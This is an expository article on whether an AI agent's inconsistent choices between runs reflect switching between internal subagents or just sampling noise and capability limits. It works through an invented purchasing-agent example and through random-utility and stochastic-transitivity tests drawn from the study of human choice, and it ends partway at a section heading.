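# Telling goal-switching between internal subagents from sampling noise and capability limits in AI agents

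## Three explanations of an agent that does not choose the same way twice

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, calling tools and reading the results. Agents often behave differently when given the same task again. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions and found that results varied between runs on 18% of them for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent. On a larger set of 87 tasks, the least consistent model succeeded at least once on 24, but succeeded all five times on only 12 of those. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran every task five times with each of 15 models and found that outcome consistency was low for all of them.

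Those counts record success and failure. Some theorists of agency ask whether the same kind of inconsistency arises because the agent pursues different goals in different runs (goal-switching). In a coalition model, this happens because the agent contains several subagents, each with its own goal, that take turns, vote, veto or bargain. The rival view is that the agent is unified and its choices follow one ordering of outcomes, possibly with errors. More ordinary causes, such as sampling noise and capability limits, can leave the same record as goal-switching.

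### The purchasing agent

In an invented example, a company instructs its purchasing agent to weigh cost against emissions. Two suppliers quote for the same order. The cheap supplier asks €100,000 and would cause 60 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. The low-emission supplier asks €112,000 and would cause 35 tonnes. The company runs the agent 100 times from the same starting point. The agent picks the cheap supplier in 60 runs and the low-emission supplier in 40.

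Two subagents with different goals could make an agent's choices vary between runs. One subagent's only goal is a low price, and the other's is low emissions. At the start of each run, the price subagent gets control with probability 0.6, and otherwise the emissions subagent does. The subagent in control pursues its goal without error.

Sampling noise around a single goal can also make an agent's choices inconsistent. The low-emission supplier costs €12,000 more and saves 25 tonnes of emissions, or €480 per tonne. An agent with a single preference ordering that values each tonne saved at slightly less than €480 is nearly indifferent between the suppliers, so a small random disturbance can change which one it chooses.

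The agent may instead have one goal and no tie between the options, but lack the skill to identify the better one. Suppose it values a tonne of emissions saved at €800, which makes the low-emission supplier clearly the right pick, but that supplier's quote gives emissions in grams per tonne-kilometre. The agent has to multiply by weight and distance, which it manages in 40% of runs. In the rest, it gets no usable figure and chooses on price.

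Under all three explanations, the agent chooses the cheap supplier with probability 0.6. If the runs are independent, the probability of exactly 60 such choices in 100 runs is about 8% under each explanation, so the likelihood ratio between any two is 1. Seeing the count therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely subagents are.

Splitting the agent's error into components doesn't separate the three explanations either. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides error into squared bias, the consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter between answers. Suppose the company wanted the low-emission supplier, coded as 0, and the agent picks the cheap one, coded as 1, 60% of the time. On a simple squared-error version of the split, the squared bias is 0.6² = 0.36 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so variance makes up 40% of the total error of 0.6.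 These figures are the same under all three explanations. The split is useful for asking whether failures resemble the pursuit of one wrong objective or a series of accidents, but switching between two stable goals would be counted partly as variance, along with the accidents.

### How a language model arrives at a choice

A language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each next position the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

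$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The program then draws one token at random with these probabilities. If the names of the two suppliers are the only candidates and their scores differ by 0.405, then at temperature 1 the odds are $e^{0.405}$, or 1.5 to 1, which is 60/40. At temperature 0.5 the difference counts double, so the odds become 2.25 to 1 and the cheap supplier gets 69%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program should, in theory, always draw the top-scoring token. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could and still saw runs differ. They give rounding in the arithmetic and changing load on the servers as possible causes. They could not set a temperature at all for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

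Each run, or episode, starts with a fresh context that contains only the instruction and the quotes. The network's weights don't change between runs either. Because no run has any record of which supplier won last time, two subagents cannot strictly alternate from one run to the next. At most, a random draw determines which of them gets control, and that draw must come from token sampling or numerical noise, the only things that can differ between runs here. All three explanations therefore depend on randomness, so "subagents or randomness?" is a slightly misleading question. The explanations differ in what the randomness determines: which goal the agent pursues, which of two near-equal options it names, or whether it gets a calculation right.

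The problem is worse in an agent, because a single episode chains together thousands of such draws, and every token the model writes becomes part of what it reads next. Suppose the purchasing agent opens with the plan "compare prices first" with probability 0.6 or "compare emissions first" with probability 0.4, and then follows the plan's lead 99% of the time. The cheap supplier wins with probability 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598. Each run looks single-minded, although one early draw largely determined its outcome. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats varying plans as one of three candidate sources of unreliability in agents that operate a computer, along with ambiguous instructions and randomness in decoding and in the environment. The purchasing agent's instruction is ambiguous too, because "weigh cost against emissions" gives no weights, so a perfectly competent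 agent could settle on a different reading each time.

Whether "compare emissions first" should be called a subagent depends on what the runs that begin this way share beyond this one order. If the agent in those runs also ranks a third supplier, a shipping route and next month's order as someone who cared about emissions would, the term starts to be useful.

### Where coalition models come from

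The usual case for modelling a capable system as a unified agent rests on coherence theorems. Roughly, a system whose choices don't maximise a utility function (a number for each outcome, higher being better) either wastes resources or can be exploited. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, found a gap in this argument, because preferences can be incomplete.

His example is an agent that prefers either a pepperoni pizza or a mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. Between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, it keeps whichever it already has, whereas an indifferent agent would swap back and forth for free. Nobody can drain money from this agent through a cycle of trades, because its preferences contain no cycle. A two-member committee behaves the same way if one member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, the other wants mushrooms and doesn't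 care about pepperoni, and every change needs the consent of both. Each member blocks the swap that would remove its topping, but both allow the missing topping to be added.

Wentworth generalises this to show that some committee requiring unanimity can reproduce any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The smallest such committee has as many members as the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is the smallest number of rankings such that the agent prefers B to A exactly when every ranking places B above A. For the pizzas, that number is two.

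The same device covers path dependence, where a choice depends on how the agent got to where it is. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. One can split "New York" into two internal states that look alike from outside. No route leads from one to the other, so the agent never has occasion to prefer either. His main real-world case is a financial market, in which the distribution of wealth among traders is hidden state of this kind. (In a language model with a fresh context, any such hidden state has to build up within the episode.)

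Wentworth's model predicts that the purchasing agent will stay with whichever supplier already holds the contract. It doesn't predict a 60/40 split, because his committee is deterministic, and he describes extending it to uncertainty as a wide-open problem.

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind about how stable committees of subagents are. In Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John and David have to share a pizza. John ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy, and David ranks anchovy over pepperoni over mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and can only get pepperoni by trading for anchovy first, John vetoes the first trade and David would veto the second, so they keep the mushroom.

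They can do better with a contract in which John gives up his veto on mushroom-to-anchovy trades and David gives up his on anchovy-to-pepperoni trades. If one trade comes up more often than the other, the waivers have to be random. Suppose the mushroom-to-anchovy trade would come up in 10 meals out of 100 and the anchovy-to-pepperoni trade in 20. John then always waives his veto, and David waives his with probability one half. Leaving knock-on trades aside, ten meals move from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni. Anchovy is as common as before, pepperoni has replaced mushroom in ten meals, and both men gain. When both waivers are in force, the pair has one complete ordering, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the only preferences that don't change under such contracts are those of a utility maximiser.

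The paper lists several weaknesses in its own account. Its subagents ignore the future when they trade but plan ahead when they sign contracts. Two subagents that expect different trades may find no contract that suits both. And if values change as information arrives, the subagents may need to commit to a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, rejects the conclusion. He proposes a rule under which an agent looks ahead at the plans open to it, discards any that is strictly worse than another, and picks freely among the rest, provided the plan it picks was not strictly worse than one open to it earlier. An agent that holds mushroom and sees both trades coming would immediately discard "keep the mushroom", because trading through anchovy to pepperoni is better. Anchovy and pepperoni both remain permissible, with no preference between them,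 and no contract is needed. Petersen proves that agents with this rule avoid dominated plans even under uncertainty. He also bounds how far an agent's behaviour can drift towards a complete ordering when it has not conceived of the choices ahead.

Petersen seems to be right about agents that can look ahead. Wentworth and Lorell's argument still applies to short-sighted agents whose preferences were shaped by something more far-sighted, and they name gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, as one candidate. Petersen's reply also makes choice data harder to interpret. Petersen gives the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water and picks arbitrarily. A purchasing agent like that mule could produce a 60/40 split without turn-taking, a near-tie or any lack of skill.

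Richard Ngo's "coalitional agency" is one of two further proposals that are more ambitious and less finished. Ngo objects to the standard way of merging utility maximisers, which gives the merged agent a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, in direct proportion. The merged agent gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight or, if the weights are equal, is indifferent between giving it to Alice and giving it to Bob. Alice and Bob might agree to toss a coin, but an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. Ngo proposes that the members bargain over decision procedures and look for ones under which nobody gains by lying or breaking the agreement, such as having one person cut the cake and the other choose. He treats a subagent as a roughly self-consistent cluster of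 beliefs and goals, so the number of subagents in an agent depends on how much consistency one requires. He suggests prediction markets for combining beliefs, auctions for choosing actions and votes for settling values, but calls all of this vague and tentative.

Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, compares a trained model to a company with departments or a state with citizens, since one part of the model might track helpfulness and another harmlessness. He wants, but does not claim to have, a formalism that treats the whole and its parts as the same type of mathematical object, can express conflict between levels, and represents something like intention. For now, he follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating a thing as an agent if attributing beliefs and desires to it helps to predict what it does.

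### Four ways a coalition could decide

"The agent is a coalition" is too loose to test until someone specifies how the coalition decides.

Under turn-taking, one member decides alone for a while. If a random draw gives member $i$ control with probability $\beta_i$, and that member would choose outcome $o$ with probability $P_i(o)$, then the whole agent chooses $o$ with probability $\sum_i \beta_i P_i(o)$. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, call this linear pooling and note that it amounts to a random dictatorship. If a turn lasts a whole episode, choices within an episode should hang together. Put two similar orders to the purchasing agent in one run: independent noise gives the same kind of supplier both times in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of runs, while turn-taking gives it in all of them. (A real test has to allow for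 the fact that the model reads its own first answer before giving the second, which could make a unified agent repeat itself too.)

Majority voting gives the same result whenever the ballots are the same, so it produces a 60/40 split only if some members change their votes. A consistent cycle in the agent's preferences is better evidence of majority voting. If three members rank three suppliers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Under Ngo's preferred voting rule, the agent draws one ballot at random, so data from a single decision look the same as they would if the members took turns.

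If the agent works like a committee with vetoes, its choice should depend on the default, which here is the supplier that holds the current contract. The choice should change when the default changes and hardly vary while it stays the same. The hypothetical 60–40 split is therefore evidence against a pure veto model, unless the agent creates its own default, for instance by drafting an order to whichever supplier it read about first. Distinguishing this from other kinds of path dependence requires tests designed for that purpose.

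Bargaining should produce compromise, and compromise needs something to settle on. Add a middle supplier, moderately priced and moderately clean. Lee and colleagues also study logarithmic pooling, which adds up the members' weighted log-probabilities and applies softmax to the sum. It can serve as a rough stand-in for a bargained outcome. With weights of 0.6 for the price subagent and 0.4 for the emissions subagent, and invented preferences for each, the two rules come apart:

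| | Cheap | Middle | Low-emission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price subagent alone | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Emissions subagent alone | 2% | 28% | 70% |
| Turn-taking (linear pool) | 43% | 28% | 29% |
| Compromise (logarithmic pool) | 32% | 53% | 16% |

Neither member picks the middle supplier more than 28% of the time, yet the compromise picks it in more than half of the runs. This could not show up on a menu of two suppliers. Lee and colleagues measure a member's welfare by its own log-probabilities and prove that, with only two outcomes, no logarithmic pool of two distinct members makes one better off without making the other worse off. With three or more outcomes, all members can gain. Bargainers may also agree on a lottery, as John and David did. If the members drew new lots in every episode, the result would again look like turn-taking, this time between whole orderings.

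### A description or a mechanism

People who speak of subagents may mean either that the agent behaves as a coalition would, or that its network contains separable parts that each evaluate the options and a process that combines their evaluations. Wentworth's result about committees is a claim of the first kind. It shows that a committee can represent the agent's preferences, but not what produces them.

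Claims of the first kind can be very easy to make. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be factored, by logarithmic pooling, into any number of distinct subagents. For the purchasing agent, we could pool with equal weights one subagent that picks the cheap supplier 90% of the time and another that picks it 20% of the time, which gives odds of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.2}$ to $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.8}$, or 1.5 to 1. A pair at 80% and 36% gives the same odds, as do infinitely many others. Such pairs exist whether the agent is near a tie or cannot convert grams per tonne-kilometre. Lee and colleagues say explicitly that these subagents need not correspond to any circuit or persona inside a trained model. A subagent description becomes informative when it predicts choices that were not used to construct it, which is roughly Kulveit's test.

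Repeated trials, formal models of noisy choice and reversals predicted in advance all rely on the record of choices, so they can support or refute a description of the agent as switching between subagents. Competence checks also bear on that description, by ruling out lack of skill as an alternative explanation. A temperature sweep intervenes inside the agent, but only in the sampling step, which a unified agent also has. Evidence for subagents as a mechanism has to come from inside the network, through methods already shown to work on agents that were deliberately built with subagents. Behaviour can also fail to reveal subagents that exist. If the members of a coalition had settled on one complete preference ordering during training, in the way Wentworth and Lorell describe, the coalition would choose exactly as a unified agent does.

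## Random-utility models: one noisy ordering or several orderings

A 60/40 split between two suppliers is compatible with almost any account of how the agent chooses. The company learns more by adding a third supplier and having the agent choose between two at a time. If the agent picks A over B in 60% of runs and B over C in 60%, most models of choice allow only certain rates of picking A over C, and the allowed rates differ between models. Below, p(A,B) is the probability that the agent picks A when it must pick either A or B, so p(B,A) = 1 − p(A,B).

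### One score per option, with noise

The simplest model comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce. Each option has a positive weight $v$, and the agent picks options in proportion to their weights:

$$p(A,B)=\frac{v_A}{v_A+v_B}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}},\qquad u=\ln v$$

Statisticians call the two-option case the Bradley-Terry model. The right-hand form is the softmax function with two candidates and a temperature of 1. The odds of A over B are $v_A/v_B$, so the odds of A over C are the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If p(A,B) = p(B,C) = 0.6, both odds are 1.5, the odds of A over C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and Luce's model requires p(A,C) to be 2.25/3.25 ≈ 0.69.

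L. L. Thurstone's older model puts the variation into the options' values. The value of A at the moment of choice is a normal random variable with mean $u_A$ and standard deviation (spread) $\sigma_A$, and the agent picks whichever option is worth more at that moment. If the fluctuations are independent,

$$p(A,B)=\Phi\left(\frac{u_A-u_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the same spread for every option, two probabilities of 0.6 lead to 0.694 for A against C, where Luce's model gives 0.692. It would take hundreds of thousands of runs to tell these apart, and nothing about subagents depends on it. Luce's model even has the same structure as Thurstone's, with a skewed "extreme-value" distribution in place of the normal one. Both are single-ordering models. The scores stay put, and only the noise changes from run to run.

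### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Stochastic transitivity lets one test many such models together, without committing to a formula. Label the options so that the agent picks A over B, and B over C, at least half the time. Then the conditions are:

- weak: p(A,C) is at least 0.5
- moderate: p(A,C) is at least the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C)
- strong: p(A,C) is at least the larger of the two

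If p(A,B) = 0.7 and p(B,C) = 0.6, then p(A,C) must be at least 0.5 under weak stochastic transitivity, 0.6 under moderate and 0.7 under strong, while Luce's model fixes it at about 0.78. These conditions can be applied to any agent that makes choices. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* uses them to grade worms' choices between odours. To allow for measurement error, the analysis redraws each set of three results 10,000 times within its margin of error and records how often each grade occurs.

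Strong transitivity holds when each option has one score and the noise is independent and equally large for all options. A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so it is at least as large as either. With equal noise, a larger lead means a higher choice probability.

Equal noise is a substantial assumption, though. Take Thurstone scores with means 2, 1 and 0 and spreads 3, 0.1 and 0.1. Supplier A might be a firm with a long, vague quote, so that the agent's estimate of its value varies a lot between runs. The formula then gives

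- p(A,B) = Φ(1/3.0) = 0.63
- p(B,C) = Φ(1/0.14), or about 1
- p(A,C) = Φ(2/3.0) = 0.75

Strong transitivity would require p(A,C) to be about 1. The agent's choices violate this requirement badly, even though the agent has one set of scores and never changes its goal.

Moderate transitivity still holds under unequal normal noise. A's lead over C is exactly the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, while the spread of the A–C difference is at most the sum of the other two spreads. The ratio of lead to spread for A against C therefore can't fall below the smaller of the other two ratios.

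Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) write in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that all random-utility models satisfy strong transitivity. This is true of the models they define, in which the noise has the same distribution for every option, but not of Thurstone's model in general. Violations of strong transitivity in a language model's choices are therefore evidence against a single ordering with equal noise, but a single ordering with unequal noise is still possible.

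Weak transitivity is much less restrictive. It holds exactly when one can score the options so that the agent picks the higher-scoring one more than half the time and splits evenly between options with equal scores. The error rate can differ from pair to pair, as long as it stays below one half.

It is also easy to test badly. Suppose an agent is indifferent between three suppliers and tosses a fair coin for every choice. The majority in each pair is then equally likely to favor either supplier, and two of the eight possible sets of majorities are cycles. An evaluator who checks only the majorities will see a cycle 25% of the time, for any odd number of runs per pair (so that there are no ties). With five suppliers, only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of majorities are free of cycles, so the indifferent agent looks cyclic 88% of the time.

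### Several orderings, one drawn at random

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) begins with a doctoral student, Jim, who repeatedly asks his advisor to choose between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B), the library over the coffee shop (C), and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30, so Jim starts to doubt her rationality.

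She always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches equally often in three buildings. Her rankings from these buildings are ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of these rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and one puts A above C, so p(A,B) = p(B,C) = 2/3 and p(A,C) = 1/3. Weak transitivity fails, although she followed a consistent ranking on every occasion.

This is a mixture of orderings. Each ordering $r$ has a probability $\pi_r$, and the agent chooses by whichever ordering the draw produces:

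$$p(A,B)=\sum_{r\,:\,A\text{ above }B}\pi_r$$

Mixtures can break weak transitivity, but they have a constraint of their own. In any one ordering, at least one and at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true. Averaging over orderings keeps the total between those limits, so, as *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* puts the condition, p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) lies between 1 and 2. Since p(C,A) = 1 − p(A,C), the upper limit is the triangle inequality:

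$$p(A,B)+p(B,C)-p(A,C)\le 1$$

Jim's advisor scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly the limit. Another student, Bob, has an advisor who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. These choices score 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is over the limit, even though they satisfy weak transitivity and look much more sensible to Jim. No rotation of classrooms could produce them, because anyone who ranks places by distance and makes the first two choices 90% of the time would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

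The probabilities p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) are the coordinates of a point in a cube. Six of the cube's eight corners are orderings and the other two are cycles. Mixing orderings means averaging their corners, so the mixtures fill the solid with those six corners, called the linear ordering polytope. The triangle inequalities cut off the two cyclic corners, leaving two thirds of the cube's volume. Weak transitivity instead removes a smaller cube at each cyclic corner, leaving three quarters.

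Neither weak transitivity nor the triangle inequality implies the other. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) show this with two examples in *Do large language models rank moral values?* Probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.5 satisfy weak transitivity but break the triangle inequality, and probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 do the reverse. Moderate transitivity implies both conditions.

With up to five options, some mixture of orderings reproduces all the choice probabilities if every set of three options satisfies the triangle inequalities. With six or more, a set of probabilities can satisfy every triangle inequality and still fit no mixture. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) reports that nobody has a complete list of the further inequalities for large sets, and that finding one is computationally intractable in general.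 An evaluator can still check a particular set of probabilities by searching for weights on the orderings that reproduce it. Wasson and colleagues had seven options, and therefore 5,040 orderings, and tested against the orderings directly. An evaluator who can choose the menu should probably use no more than five options.

### Two hypotheses with one name

Economists mostly use "random-utility model" for a fixed score per option plus noise. Regenwetter and colleagues find this a little odd, since the utilities in such a model aren't random. They use the term for the general version, in which the utilities can have any joint probability distribution as long as ties never happen. Block and Marschak proved in 1960 that, for choices between pairs, this general version is equivalent to a mixture of orderings. Each draw of utilities puts the options in some order, and the total probability of the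 draws that give ordering $r$ is $\pi_r$. Conversely, numbering the places in an ordering turns it into a set of utilities.

The narrow version describes a unified agent with noise, while the general version matches, term for term, a coalition of subagents that take turns. The turn-taking formula, $\sum_i \beta_i P_i(o)$, reduces to the sum over orderings above when every subagent has a complete ordering and makes no errors.

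Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, noted that the literature uses "random utility model" in different ways, and the confusion has carried over to work on language models. Chawla and colleagues reject a "random utility model" and argue for several orderings. Wasson and colleagues report that most of their sets of choices violate a "general random utility model", which is evidence against several orderings. The similar terms could lead a reader to think the two papers agree.

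The hypotheses are opposed as stories about an agent, but mathematically the narrow version is a special case of the general one (as long as the noise belongs to the options and ties have probability zero). A unified Luce agent with weights 2.25, 1.5 and 1 has p(A,B) = p(B,C) = 0.6 and p(A,C) = 0.69. Now build an ordering by drawing the first place in proportion to the weights, then the second place from the two options that remain. ABC comes up with probability (2.25/4.75) × (1.5/2.5) = 28%. The other orderings follow in the same way:

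| ABC | BAC | ACB | CAB | BCA | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 22% | 19% | 13% | 10% | 8% |

The orderings with A above B add up to 28 + 19 + 13 = 60%, those with B above C to 60%, and those with A above C to 69%. Six subagents taking turns in these proportions would produce the same pairwise percentages as one noisy agent, so passing the triangle test is not evidence for subagents.

The choice probabilities also don't determine how many orderings there are. Three even splits could come from two subagents with opposite rankings, six subagents taking equal turns, or coin flips.

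Incomplete preferences cause a similar problem. Petersen's mule can't compare hay with water. If its options are a small pile of hay (A), a bucket of water (B) and a larger pile of hay (C), it always takes C over A and effectively tosses a coin whenever water is involved, so p(A,B) = p(B,C) = 0.5 and p(A,C) = 0. Weak transitivity fails, and the triangle sum is exactly 1. Two subagents taking equal turns, one with the ordering CAB and the other with BCA, would produce the same three probabilities.

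Forcing a choice hides the difference between the mule and subagents that take turns, each with a complete ordering. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people answer that they have no preference, and one can easily give an agent the same option. The mule should use it, but the turn-taking subagents shouldn't need to.

Even a real mixture of orderings needn't mean several goals. Jim's advisor has one goal, a short walk, and only her starting point varies. An AI agent that begins every run from the same prompt has no such variation from outside, but its own first few sentences could differ between runs and affect its later choices as the advisor's starting point affects hers.

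### Cycles with and without a coalition

The purchasing agent could have three subagents: one for price that ranks the suppliers ABC, one for emissions that ranks them BCA, and one for delivery time that ranks them CAB. If they take equal turns, the agent's record looks like that of Jim's advisor. If they vote, every run produces the same majority cycle, so p(A,B) = 1, p(B,C) = 1 and p(A,C) = 0. The triangle sum is then 2, which exceeds the limit by the largest possible amount. The subagents and their rankings are the same in both cases. An evaluator who takes a failed triangle test as proof that there are no subagents would be wrong about the voting coalition.

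Noisy voting can also pass the test. If each subagent's ballot matches its own ranking 90% of the time, independently of the others, the coalition picks A over B with probability 0.83, and likewise for B over C and C over A. The triangle sum is then 1.48, which fails the test. If the ballots are less than about 76% reliable, the sum drops below 1 and the coalition passes, so neither result rules out voting.

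A unified agent can also break the triangle inequality because it lacks a skill. Suppose the agent ranks the suppliers ABC and can easily compare A with B and B with C, but has to guess between A and C because their quotes use different units and it cannot convert them. It then chooses A over B, B over C and A over C with probabilities 1, 1 and 0.5, which is one of Wasson and colleagues' examples and has a triangle sum of 1.5. If the agent consistently misreads the units instead of guessing, it picks C over A every time, and its choices form a perfect cycle. Testing whether the agent can compare A with C would be more useful here than any number of further runs.

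A single rule can also produce cycles. Suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9, lottery B pays 1, 6 or 8, and lottery C pays 3, 5 or 7, each amount with probability one third. All three pay 5 on average. An agent whose rule is "take the lottery that is more likely to pay more" picks A over B, B over C and C over A, because the chosen lottery pays more in five of the nine possible combinations each time. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this effect, the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, and found that cycles could be the most common pattern in people's choices between them.

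### The dispute over human choices

Psychologists have argued about cycles in human choice for over fifty years. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, claimed that people show consistent and predictable cycles under the right conditions. His main experiment used five gambles in which better prizes came with lower chances of winning. In a later replication with updated prizes, the gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40, in steps of 1/24 and $1.40. Someone who ignores a difference of 1/24 will prefer the bigger prize in each neighbouring pair. But the first and last gambles differ by 4/24, which is hard to ignore, so the same person chooses the one with the better chance. This completes a cycle and, like the lottery rule, requires no subagents.

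Tversky selected eight students who seemed prone to cyclic choices from 18 volunteers and had each choose 20 times between the gambles in each pair. He then tested their choices for weak transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues object that this test cannot distinguish cyclic preferences from transitive preferences that vary. They also note that Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with the correct statistics and found only one significant violation.

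Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequalities instead. Six of Tversky's eight students had choice shares outside the polytope, but only one significantly so. Testing for significance here requires a special test, because the usual chi-squared distribution is wrong when the hypothesis consists of inequalities. Random error can easily push observed shares outside the polytope when the true probabilities are near its boundary. The true probabilities of Jim's advisor lie exactly on the boundary, so random error alone would put her observed shares outside about half the time.

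They also ran a new experiment with 18 students, without preselection, on three sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting data sets, two violated the triangle inequalities significantly, both from the same person. Two or three would be expected by chance at a 5% significance level. The test also had some power to detect violations, since it correctly rejected the mixture model in 77% of 1,000 simulated alternatives outside the polytope.

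Counting violations would have been a poor substitute. One of Tversky's students broke six of the 20 triangle inequalities with a p-value of 0.34, while another broke just one with a p-value of 0.20. Counting cycles is no better. If the whole numbers from 0 to 101 are ranked with larger numbers preferred, reversing only the preference between 0 and 2 creates one cycle, while reversing only the preference between 0 and 101 creates 100. In a related commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticize the brain-imaging study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* for using an index of intransitivity that was not based on a model of choice.

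Birnbaum accepts much of this, including the criticism of weak transitivity, but thinks the triangle inequality has the same defect. He compares two imaginary people who each make all three choices in 100 rounds. One is transitive in every round, following ABC in 33 rounds, CAB in 33 and BCA in 34. The other is cyclic in every round, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 rounds and the exact reverse in 34. Both choose A over B in about 2/3 of rounds, B over C in about 2/3 and A over C in about 1/3, so both pass the triangle test even though the second person is never transitive.

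Birnbaum seems clearly right on this point, and Regenwetter and colleagues concede that they can't rule out mixtures of intransitive preferences. They reply that a mixture of orderings fits so many data sets so simply that a rival model would have to do very well to replace it. That is a reasonable argument for preferring the simpler model of human choice, but it helps less when the question is whether a coalition inside an AI agent takes turns or votes. *Note on Birnbaum and Wan 2020* reports simulations in which tests of weak transitivity and the triangle inequality could not determine whether a transitive or an intransitive process had generated the data.

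Birnbaum addresses this by keeping the whole pattern of answers from each round. For an agent, this means asking for all three choices in one episode and recording them together, although the agent will then see its earlier answers when it gives the later ones.

He also objects that a pure mixture of orderings does not allow for mistakes. People who lift a gold coin of 100 grams and one of 105 grams will judge the lighter one heavier about 20% of the time. A pure mixture model would imply that they prefer less gold on those occasions. Applied to an AI agent, the same model would attribute every mistake to another subagent. Birnbaum's own true-and-error model allows for both changing preferences and mistakes.

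The two sides also disagree about whether a participant's answers are independent of one another. The statistical test assumes that they are, and Regenwetter and colleagues put unrelated choices in between to make this plausible. Birnbaum reanalysed their data and found that, for 15 of the 18 participants, answers from two rounds tended to differ more the further apart the rounds were, which suggests that preferences drifted. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered in *Reply* that the data pass an established test of independence, and that Birnbaum's new tests have unknown error rates.

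This part of the dispute matters less for AI agents because each episode starts from a fresh context with the same weights, so separate episodes are much closer to independent draws than one person's answers over an afternoon. The main exception is when the provider changes the system. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, left out closed commercial models partly because their operators often update the underlying systems, so the same model version may give different results later.

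Birnbaum agrees that there is little evidence for the cycles Tversky described. From his own earlier data, he estimates that only about 1% of participants had truly cyclic preferences over the three gambles he analysed. But he singles out one participant in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment who chose gamble C over B 80% of the time, D over C 85% and E over D 90%, yet E over B only 20%. If these choices came from a mixture of orderings, the participant would have to choose E over B at least 55% of the time. However, five gambles give five sets of four in which such a violation could appear, and Birnbaum leaves open whether this one is more than chance.

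Some researchers consider the matter open. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that many individuals predictably break weak transitivity in six replications of Tversky's task. *Identifying nontransitive preferences* combines repeated choices with response times to find cycles that no form of noise in the choices can explain.

### Which result rules out which model

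In the table, "out" means the model cannot produce the result, and "possible" means it can. These labels assume that the evaluator knows the choice probabilities exactly. If the evaluator only has estimated shares, a result marked "out" counts against the model only if it is statistically significant. The turn-taking row assumes subagents that make no mistakes. If they guess on some pairs and not on others, they can break the triangle inequality too. The incomplete-preferences row applies to menus of up to five options.

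| Model | Odds don't multiply | Strong transitivity fails | Moderate transitivity fails | Weak transitivity fails | Triangle inequality fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce | out | out | out | out | out |
| One score per option, equal independent noise | possible | out | out | out | out |
| One score per option, normal noise of unequal spread | possible | possible | out | out | out |
| One ordering, separate error rate below one half for each pair | possible | possible | possible | out | possible |
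| Incomplete preferences, fair coin toss where neither option is better | possible | possible | possible | possible | out |
| Subagents with fixed orderings, taking turns | possible | possible | possible | possible | out |
| Subagents deciding by majority vote | possible | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| One agent with a cyclic rule or a consistent misreading | possible | possible | possible | possible | possible |

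## What language models' pairwise choices show

Researchers have tried both kinds of random-utility model on language models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One group found that a single set of scores fits better as models get larger. A second found several orderings in most of the cases it tested, and a third found that most sets of choices did not fit any mixture of orderings. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the groups measured and how they pooled the answers.

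### One score per outcome

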